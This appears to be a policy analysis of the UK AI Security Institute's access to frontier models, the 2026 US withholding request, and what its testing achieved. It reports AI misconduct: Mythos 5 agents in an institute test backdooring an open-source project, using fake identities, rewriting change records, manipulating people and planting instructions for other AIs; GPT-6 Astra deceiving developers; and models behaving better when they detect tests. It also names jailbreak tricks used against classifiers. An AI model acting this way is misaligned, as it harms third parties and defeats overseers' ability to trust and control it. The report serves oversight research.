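OpenAI kept sharing models with the institute after dropping its promise to do so from its policy. Anthropic has shared its major models since the middle of 2024, with one important exception, and Google DeepMind has shared at least some of its own. These companies have given more access than their written commitments require, but it is hard to say how much more because ministers will not disclose which models the institute receives. The arrangement came under serious strain in September 2026, when Anthropic held back a major model and the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers.

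Companies can mean very different things when they say they have given "access". In the most limited form, a tester types questions into the same interface as any customer. If the chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the information or a safeguard is blocking it. The tester needs a version with the safeguards switched off to find out what the model can do. When testing whether the safeguards would stop a determined criminal, it helps to know how they work, which only the developer can explain. This testing takes time, so access given three days before launch is nearly useless.

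### From the Bletchley agreement to the first joint tests

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that governments and companies would work together to test new models before and after release. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The United States joined the plan, but China did not, although it had signed the summit's general declaration.

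The plan went further than the promise of June 2023, when only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had offered early or priority access. But it was a non-binding statement by the summit's chair. It set no minimum testing period and did not specify what testers could see. It also gave each government responsibility for external evaluation of the models developed in its own country, in collaboration with other governments where appropriate. The most advanced models were usually developed in the United States.

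In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a problem. In April Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute their newest models before release, and that Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so. Hogarth had announced two months earlier that pre-release testing had begun. Both accounts could be accurate if the institute had early access to one developer's models, which would be far less than Sunak had led people to expect. The first results the institute published, in May, covered five unnamed models that the public could already use.

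Company leaders told Politico that testing posed practical problems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not go through separate procedures in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Clegg had a point, because a developer that let 20 governments run separate tests before each launch would face long delays. His answer also implied that Britain's early start and larger team might matter less in getting access than the developer's nationality.

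Anthropic changed course within two months. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that the British institute had tested the model beforehand and shared the results with its American counterpart. In August the American institute signed its own testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and OpenAI's o1, released in full in December.

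Their scientists tested both models for biological and cyber capabilities and for skill at software and AI development, and also examined Claude's safeguards. They published the results a few weeks after each launch and cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources. Joint testing largely answered Clegg's objection, since a developer could satisfy two governments in one exercise. But it made access easier for Britain partly because the US government wanted access too, and that could change.

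### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the secrecy about access

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took several weeks to publish a detailed account of its safety tests. That August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. They asked Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name the outside bodies that tested each model, with dates. They also asked it to define "deployment" as the point when the public can first use a model. Google had labelled its March release experimental, and a company that sets its own definition of deployment could count tests run after a public release as pre-deployment testing.

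Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through safety checks by the institute and other testers. This did not settle the complaint, because Google did not say when the checks took place. The government would have learned about the model from a test in May, but that test could not have affected the decision to release it in March.

Google DeepMind did give the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted this and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. Narayan answered that the government gave no "running commentary" on which models it had access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

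That is a fair reason for silence before a launch, when even a model's existence may be a trade secret, but a much weaker one afterwards. The government could publish a quarterly list of released models, with the date the institute received each one, without revealing anything about how they work. Without this, the public has to rely on developers' announcements, and a developer that refused access has no reason to announce it. The secrecy also rules out the Commons science committee's 2024 proposal to name developers that refuse access.

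Public information suggests that the access had become much deeper by then, at least at two companies. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development. The researchers saw non-public configurations and internal security information, and they worked with early safeguards and with data from its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, while trying to get past these defenses. OpenAI described a similar arrangement that autumn. This is the "deep" access that Whittaker noted, and it goes far beyond what an ordinary customer gets.

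Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. That total is impressive for a team that had struggled to get early access to any two years before, but it doesn't show how early the institute received each model or how long its scientists had to test it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that month, shows why those details matter. OpenAI released a version to the public and relied on safeguards to block the most dangerous requests. *Transformer's GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards that works across many requests. The institute had seen the model early, but it could not then verify that the safeguards in the final, released configuration were effective, as the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard later pointed out in the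 Commons.

### Who was giving access by July 2026

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users. On 12 June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. In July *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

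The Commons science committee warned on 7 July that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, as eWeek reported in *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

Narayan defended the voluntary system the next day, in evidence printed in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He told MPs that, outside the United States, only Britain could evaluate closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. When Maynard asked whether that meant all the models or only some, Narayan said he didn't know about the first generation, but that the institute had evaluated all the recent "core frontier models" from those three companies.

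Maynard then questioned the quality of the access. He cited GPT-5.5's unverified safeguards and said the institute had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was compressed. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee further details, but he did not say the window had been long enough. He later told Maynard that the institute got its first look "well before deployment", which is hard to reconcile with a compressed window unless the scientists needed much more time than they had.

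Narayan mainly argued that no country, at least outside the United States, was getting models before release because a statute required it. Britain was getting them because it had built a team that companies wanted to work with, so he asked why it should change its method. This is good evidence that expertise can win access to models, but it shows little about what a legal duty would do, since few governments had tried to impose one. Narayan did not rule out a statute, and he described Britain's ability to evaluate the models as "very tenuous". Less than two months later, Anthropic released a model without giving it to the institute.

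The minister's list also left out Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI, which had all taken part in the Bletchley plan. This does not prove that they refused. The institute may have judged some of their models too far behind the frontier to be a priority, and the government's refusal to comment protects companies that cooperate quietly as well as those that don't cooperate. But no minister has publicly confirmed that Meta or xAI gives the institute its models before release, two and a half years after Clegg said that Meta would look first to the American institute.

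Chinese developers never joined the Bletchley testing plan. Many of them publish their models' weights, as Mistral does and as Meta does for many of its models. The institute can test these published models without anyone's permission. It can download a model, run it on its own computers for as long as it likes and remove the safeguards itself. The American institute's successor did much the same in 2025 with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

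In some ways this is deeper access than any closed developer grants, but it comes too late to affect the release. Before publication the institute depends on the developer's consent, as it does with a closed model. Narayan told the MPs that Britain had no statutory reach over openly distributed Chinese models and would have to prepare for their effects. In his October speech at Imperial College, he said such models made it "impossible to be an isolated island".

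### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos lets approved users do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that the generally available Fable blocks. The following week, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic directly. It said that the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", that no country could tackle AI's risks alone, and that the institute had tested a new OpenAI model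 before its release the week before.

Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, in which the company said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. This suggests that the US government influenced the decision, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a government review, and the British institute had still tested that model.

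The institute's own tests may have contributed to the decision on Mythos 5.1. In August the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet, and Ticong notes that Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening its containment. The pause could easily have covered Mythos 5.1, which was built partly for cybersecurity. But no public evidence links the pause to the decision, and it would not explain why American organisations still got the model.

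Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House's order to stop sharing models prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The timing makes this uncertain, because Anthropic released the model on 1 September and the request became public only on 24 September. Officials may have asked privately much earlier, but neither side has confirmed when the request was made. American pressure still seems the most likely reason, because Anthropic was already coordinating access with the government.

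OpenAI released its most advanced model, GPT-6 Astra, in the same week, on 3 September, but gave it to the institute first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If the White House already had a rule against sharing, OpenAI either ignored it or had completed the American review in time.

Once Fable 5.1 was on sale, the institute's scientists could presumably question it like any other customer and learn something about the model it shares with Mythos, but they could not see what that model did without Fable's restrictions. They had also lost the chance to test it before launch, when a developer can still change its safeguards without disrupting anyone's work. Ruberry reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier AI.

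### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said the reason was "because they're American companies" and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model.

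If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government of the country where it was built has a reasonable security argument for repairing its own systems before the model goes abroad, even to an ally. The Bletchley plan also provides a precedent, because it made each government responsible for evaluations of models developed in its country. But that plan also called for governments to work together, which the request left out.

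The White House had asked only for a delay, but a delay can have the same effect on pre-release testing as a permanent ban. If a developer finishes a model four weeks before launch and the American review takes three, the British scientists get one week. If the review overruns by a week, they get no access until the model is on sale. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as they did in 2024.

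Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far, citing Mythos 5.1, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have access to that model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed whether the institute had received them. There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic withheld one major model that month, but no firm evidence that OpenAI withheld any.

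The first reports of the request did not mention Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, and named Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models the institute could see again.

Seventeen days separated the two reports, but the restriction may have lasted longer, since officials could have made the request weeks before anyone reported it. The reversal is less well documented than the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's story, and the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The summary described American developers as free to give Britain early access, which doesn't oblige any of them to do so.

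According to Butcher, the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. This is plausible, but it is also the account British ministers would most like people to believe. American policy was shifting in other ways at the time. Two days before the Telegraph's report, President Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a step towards the kind of rule he had often dismissed. American testers may also have finished with the September models and no longer minded who saw them. Nothing in the public record suggests that the developers fought for the institute's access.

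The institute's expertise probably helped Narayan's case, because a second skilled team is useful to Washington if it wants to know whether a model is dangerous. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was much less hopeful. He thought Washington increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

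### Whether a British statute would have changed the outcome

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said in response to the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Two months earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute had renewed its call for legal powers, this time for a dedicated regulator that could force companies to give access to their models, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

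A statute could have helped because, as far as anyone has reported, the White House issued a request rather than an order. A developer with a free choice has little reason to offend its own government for the sake of British scientists, especially after that government shut down two of Anthropic's models within hours in June. A duty in British law would have given Anthropic a reason to refuse. It could have told American officials that it sold Fable 5.1 in Britain and would face a penalty there if it withheld the underlying model. The officials might have been less willing to make the request if it meant asking a company to break an ally's law.

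The duty would have been even more useful if Anthropic made the decision for its own reasons, because a British penalty would have had to outweigh only the company's preference and not an American demand. A statute could also have required developers to tell the institute in writing when they withheld a model and why, which would have cleared up most of the confusion about September.

A duty to allow testing of products released in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. To cover it, Parliament would have had to write the duty so that selling one version of a model in Britain gave the institute a right to examine the others, including the version without safeguards. Anthropic could then have avoided testing only by keeping Fable out of Britain too, and losing its British customers.

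The opposite answer is that Washington would have turned its request into an order. The June episode showed that it had the power to do so and was willing to use it without notice. A San Francisco company that receives a lawful American order will obey it and either pay the British fine or stop selling in Britain. Either way, the scientists don't get the model. The European Union's experience gives this view some support. The EU has binding rules for AI, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of talks before it began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The comparison is loose, because ENISA does not enforce those rules.

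A statute might also have made the dispute harder to settle. Narayan could ask for the institute's access back as a friendly partner offering useful work. If he had also been threatening to fine American companies, an administration that already suspected foreigners of trying to govern its technology might have refused to compromise. A disagreement over the order of testing could then have become one about sovereignty.

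A statute would help more against a reluctant company than against a determined American government. Both seem to have played a part in September 2026, though only the participants know how much each mattered. A British legal duty would probably have made it harder for Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 quietly at the start of the month. It would have helped much less if the National Cyber Director's office had insisted on withholding the model, because ministers would then have had to choose between fining a company for obeying its own government and leaving their new law unenforced.

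## Whether testing has changed what developers do

Access gives the institute's scientists only a chance to steer a company. They succeed if the company fixes a flaw because they found it, adopts their way of testing, or holds a model back because of their results. They can also influence companies indirectly, by changing what governments believe about AI.

Good public evidence shows that developers have repaired safeguards after the institute's tests, and that other evaluators have adopted its software. Ministers have also used its findings, although they had other reasons to worry. Cooperation costs a company most when it means delaying, restricting or cancelling a release, and examples of the institute's tests leading to this are much harder to find.

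### Repairs to safeguards

The most detailed accounts of repairs come from the companies. In September 2025 Anthropic described weaknesses that British and American government testers had found in its classifiers. The testers could get past an early version by adding a false note saying a human had already reviewed the request. They also got requests through by writing them in cipher or breaking them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the false-review trick and trained the classifiers to recognise disguised requests. One attack worked so broadly that the company redesigned the safeguards instead of patching them.

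OpenAI published its own account the same month. The institute had started testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser for its user. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and the company responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and more training for its classifiers. The fastest fix in OpenAI's account came within one business day, after the American institute found a way for an attacker to take over the computer systems an agent was using.

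Both companies wanted to look cooperative, and neither published the testers' reports. But they described specific weaknesses in their own products, which they had little reason to invent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. That total doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many the companies fixed before launch.

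Repairs like these are a small burden on a developer. A better classifier uses some computing power and occasionally blocks a legitimate biologist, but the product can still launch on schedule. The institute also needs time to check a repair, and it could not do so for the final version of GPT-5.5.

### Forty times longer to break in

The institute's broadest evidence on safeguards is in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests. The institute's scientists gave models tasks ranging from apprentice-level hacking to work that would need up to ten years of experience. In biology and chemistry, they compared models with PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests and studied whether AI helped non-experts with laboratory work. They tested safeguards by timing how long specialists took to find a universal jailbreak.

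The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release, included these results:

| Task | Success rate in 2023 | Success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity | Under 9% | About 50% |
| Software engineering that takes a person an hour | Below 5% | More than 40% |

In 2025, a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time. Models also outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped novices succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before.

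Safeguards had improved as well. The institute tried to get two models, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. Its specialists needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

This is an improvement, since an attacker who needs seven hours and expert skill is more likely to give up or get caught. But it doesn't make the model 40 times safer, because once someone posts a jailbreak online, others can copy it in seconds until the developer notices. The comparison also covers only two models and one kind of misuse. The institute's testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tried, and Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* noted that the strength of protection varied widely.

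Other results from the institute also suggest that safeguards have become harder to break. In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that even basic jailbreaks worked on the models it had tested. In April 2026 its specialists needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, slightly less than the seven hours in the Trends Report. The shorter time doesn't prove that progress had stopped, because the tests may have differed and the testers had more practice by then.

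### Inspect

The institute's most widely adopted product is probably Inspect, the testing software it released in May 2024. A researcher builds a test in Inspect by supplying tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a method of scoring the answers. The procedure specifies, for instance, whether the model can search the web or run code, and how many attempts it gets. The researcher can run the same test on a competitor's model, and another laboratory can repeat it to check the result.

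Shared testing software is useful because small differences in procedure can greatly change a score. A model that gets ten attempts at breaking into a computer will usually look more dangerous than one that gets a single attempt. If two teams each write their own software, they may not notice that they have tested different things.

Several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, switched to it from its own system, Vivaria. This is strong evidence that the software is good, because switching takes work and the British government had no way to require it. Inspect is also less exposed to politics than the institute's access to models is. When the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute, evaluators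 elsewhere could keep using Inspect.

However, the best-documented users of Inspect are organisations that test AI, while the government mainly wanted to influence the companies that build it. Shared testing software can make results easier to compare, but it doesn't settle how dangerous a result has to be before a company should act. A developer could run every test in Inspect, get an alarming score and still release the model.

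### The model OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

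On the same day, the institute published a report on the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without permission in simulations, and did so at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

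OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over much the same faults that the institute had found in GPT-6 Astra, so the institute's work may have encouraged OpenAI to look harder for them. But Jain based the decision on the new model's performance in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and did not credit the institute. It is unclear whether the institute had seen GPT-6.1 Astra, because the White House request to withhold new models from British testers was still in force. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution after its own agents had broken into outside organisations.

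The cancellation counts against the simplest economic view, that no AI company will give up an expensive launch while its rivals carry on. OpenAI cancelled the launch the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But it did not lose everything it had spent, because it planned to build later GPT-6 versions on the same base model. The recent break-ins had also made it riskier to sell a model that ignored its instructions. The episode is good evidence that a company can hold a model back without a law, though it provides little evidence that a government institute can get it to do so.

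Anthropic responded to the institute's August report on Mythos 5 by changing how it tested models. It did not delay the model or withdraw it from approved users.

### Finding the institute's share of the credit

Companies run their own tests, hire commercial evaluators and invite outside hackers to look for flaws, so a developer that fixes a flaw the institute reported may have already known about it or been about to find it. To measure the institute's effect, an outsider would have to know what the company would have done without the institute.

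Comparing the developer's list of flaws with the institute's would help show what the institute's testing added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's own team finds 20 flaws in a new model and the institute finds 12, six of which the company also found. The institute has then added six discoveries, although a minister might announce all 12.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. The institute found six of the company's 20, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the flaws, its 12 discoveries imply a total of 40. The two teams found 26 between them, so about 14 remain. Ecologists use this method to count fish, and software engineers have used it to estimate undiscovered bugs. It assumes the teams work independently and every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the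 estimate of remaining flaws too low.

The institute and a developer could do this calculation today, but the public can't, because the findings are partly confidential. There is good reason to keep the details secret, since describing a working attack would help others carry it out. But the institute and the developer could safely publish how many flaws each had found, how many both had found, and how many the developer had repaired before launch.

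Even with those numbers, there would be no proper comparison group. The companies that invite the institute in are probably more careful to begin with. OpenAI and Anthropic, its closest partners on safeguards, also had the best records on the White House commitments. If their models are harder to break than a less cooperative company's, the institute's help may explain little of the difference.

Company policies were changing at the same time. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as a precaution under its own safety policy. A decision like that could make a jailbreak take hours to find even without the institute. The institute helped to test those protections, so the company's policy and the institute's testing may both deserve some credit.

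Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 created a small natural experiment. The institute could time how long its specialists took to break the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version, and compare that with models it had tested before their release. Unusually weak safeguards would suggest that the earlier tests had helped. But this would be only one model, and American testers had examined the more restricted version, so strong safeguards would not prove that the institute's tests were useless.

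### When the institute's own test got out of control

In December 2025 the government said that no model in the institute's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". Seven months later, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had been acting against real people and organisations.

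Most of these agents were copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), citing Anthropic's account, reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent spent 34 hours trying to add a backdoor, a hidden way in, to a public software project. When someone questioned the code, the agent vouched for itself under another identity and rewrote the record of its changes. The project did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

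*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes other tactics. The same agent sent people files and messages to persuade them to run malicious code, and planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to pick them up. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Some of those agents found and followed the messages.

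The institute conceded in its incident report that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the agents' behaviour. Its researchers had connected the agents to the internet with some safeguards off, and had not told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. Nobody monitored the runs live. The challenge was nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards stranger methods.

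Containment matters much more when a model is tested without its safeguards, and the institute's containment was poor. It could not control its own test, at a time when it was advising companies on how to control their models. The best-documented change in practice after the incident was at the institute, which has since decided to require a justification for internet access, monitor tests in real time so that it can block an agent, and assume from the start that a capable model may overstep its task.

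Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test situation in a simulation and reported the results in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated too, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often.

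Newer Claude models attacked less, possibly because Anthropic had learned from the incident, but they were also more likely to say that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. If it was awareness, the newer models might behave as badly as the older ones outside the laboratory, despite their better scores.

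### What governments have learned from the institute

The institute has had some influence on other governments. It provided the staff who coordinated the first international scientific report on AI safety, which brought together representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help. These countries copied the model of expert testing, but we can't infer from this that any particular finding changed their minds.

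The clearest case of the institute's evidence reaching a head of government is the letter it sent Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), warned of the "significant limitations" of current safety methods and wrote that there was no reliable evidence these methods would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months".

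The directors' letter was much darker than the government's announcement of the Trends Report a year earlier, which had stressed "huge strides" in safeguards. The two are compatible, because a safeguard that stops a chatbot from helping a terrorist may do nothing to stop an agent from deceiving the people who supervise it. The directors were also writing about future systems, which no one can test yet, so ministers should read the letter as a warning from experts rather than a measurement.

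Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the next day and said he wanted the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a compact to keep AI under human control. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit that November to act.

The letter probably strengthened Burnham's case, but his concern predated it. The Straits Times reported that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. AI-assisted cyberattacks were rising sharply, and Burnham said there was evidence that attackers had used AI in an attack that forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline. Downing Street published the letter on the afternoon of his appearance, which suggests that it wanted expert support for a position it was already preparing to take.

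A prime minister still benefits from having his own scientists. Without them, he would have had to rely on the companies to explain how well their safety methods worked, and on campaigners to criticise those methods. MPs could also read the letter and judge whether his response matched it.

### When the institute and a company disagree

The developer makes the final decision in any disagreement. Jackson thought OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but found it "incredibly worrying" that a private company was making the decision. He pointed out that OpenAI had financial reasons to release its best model and that its competitors might be less careful. OpenAI had also apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

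The reports on GPT-6 Astra show how honest people could disagree. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. A developer could reasonably argue that an attack on an imaginary target is no worse than violence in a video game. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, found the behaviour concerning anyway because the model's reasoning was uncertain and "it still attacks, including targets it stated were real". Järviniemi and colleagues likewise recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model says it knows that nothing is real.

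Kirk's view seems safer after July, when agents that may have thought they were in a test attacked real people. But OpenAI did not have to accept it, or even answer it publicly. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for more than three weeks when the institute published its findings. The institute had tested the model before release, but the public does not know whether its scientists had found the problem by then, whether they warned OpenAI, or whether anyone suggested a delay.

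The institute could also be wrong. Its scientists might misread a simulation, and they badly underestimated what agents would do in their own test. A power to stop releases would therefore need to let a company appeal the institute's findings to someone who doesn't profit from the launch. At present, the company can overrule those findings itself, and the institute can only publish its objections or take them to ministers.

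## What public money can buy when private spending is far larger

A government that cannot order a company to do something can sometimes pay the company to do it. Funding was the first tool ministers announced for frontier AI. They promised £100 million in April 2023 and have since promised several times as much. The money has paid for one of the largest public teams of its kind in the world, but it gives ministers very little influence over the leading developers, who don't need it.

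### The institute's budget, staff and computers

Ministers have announced the AI Security Institute's funding in separate sums, often without saying how many years each would cover. The institute received £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The institute itself puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, put total government backing at £360 million. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million without stating a period.

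Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that on 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, put the institute's funding at £80 million a year. That equals the £240 million spread over three years, so she may have left out the October money. If ministers also spread the October money over three years, the institute would have £120 million a year.

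Staff numbers have grown faster than the budget. The science department had one AI researcher in June 2023. By the following May, the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Our fourth progress report* (2024), and it now has over 100 technical staff. In one of its advertisements, *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, the institute says most job offers are for between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, made up of an ordinary civil service salary and a "technical allowance". The ordinary salary at the lowest listed grade is only £40,850, so without the allowance the institute would struggle to hire anyone with the technical skills it needs.

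Many of the AI Security Institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, The Star reported. The institute's *Careers* page lists attractions besides pay, including unreleased models to study and freedom from "product pressure". Some staff call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. The same page describes Geoffrey Irving as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, though pay may have had nothing to do with either departure. A tester who moves to a developer could improve the company's safety work, but the institute then has to train a replacement.

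The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing, which it shares with academics and the rest of government. One of the machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 advanced chips, while the data centre xAI opened in Memphis in 2024 started with 100,000. Public computing plans have also been unsteady. Labour shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh a month after taking office in 2024, then revived it the following summer.

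### Twenty-five thousand to one

Metreweli compared the institute's £80 million with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year, a ratio of 25,000 to one. The gap was much narrower in 2023, when the Taskforce's first £100 million was roughly what a developer spent on training one leading model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion in one funding round, more than 140 times the institute's £66 million.

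The 25,000 figure is a poor guide to whether the institute can do its job. A worldwide total of that size must include data centres, chips and software for all kinds of businesses, and only part of it pays for developing frontier models. Testing a model also costs far less than training one, though it takes rare skills and some computing. The Star's reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied.

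By April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models. If it had spent the entire £360 million on those tests, the cost would have been about £12 million per model. The same money also covers research and grants, so the true cost must be far lower, and Britain can afford to test every leading model it is given access to.

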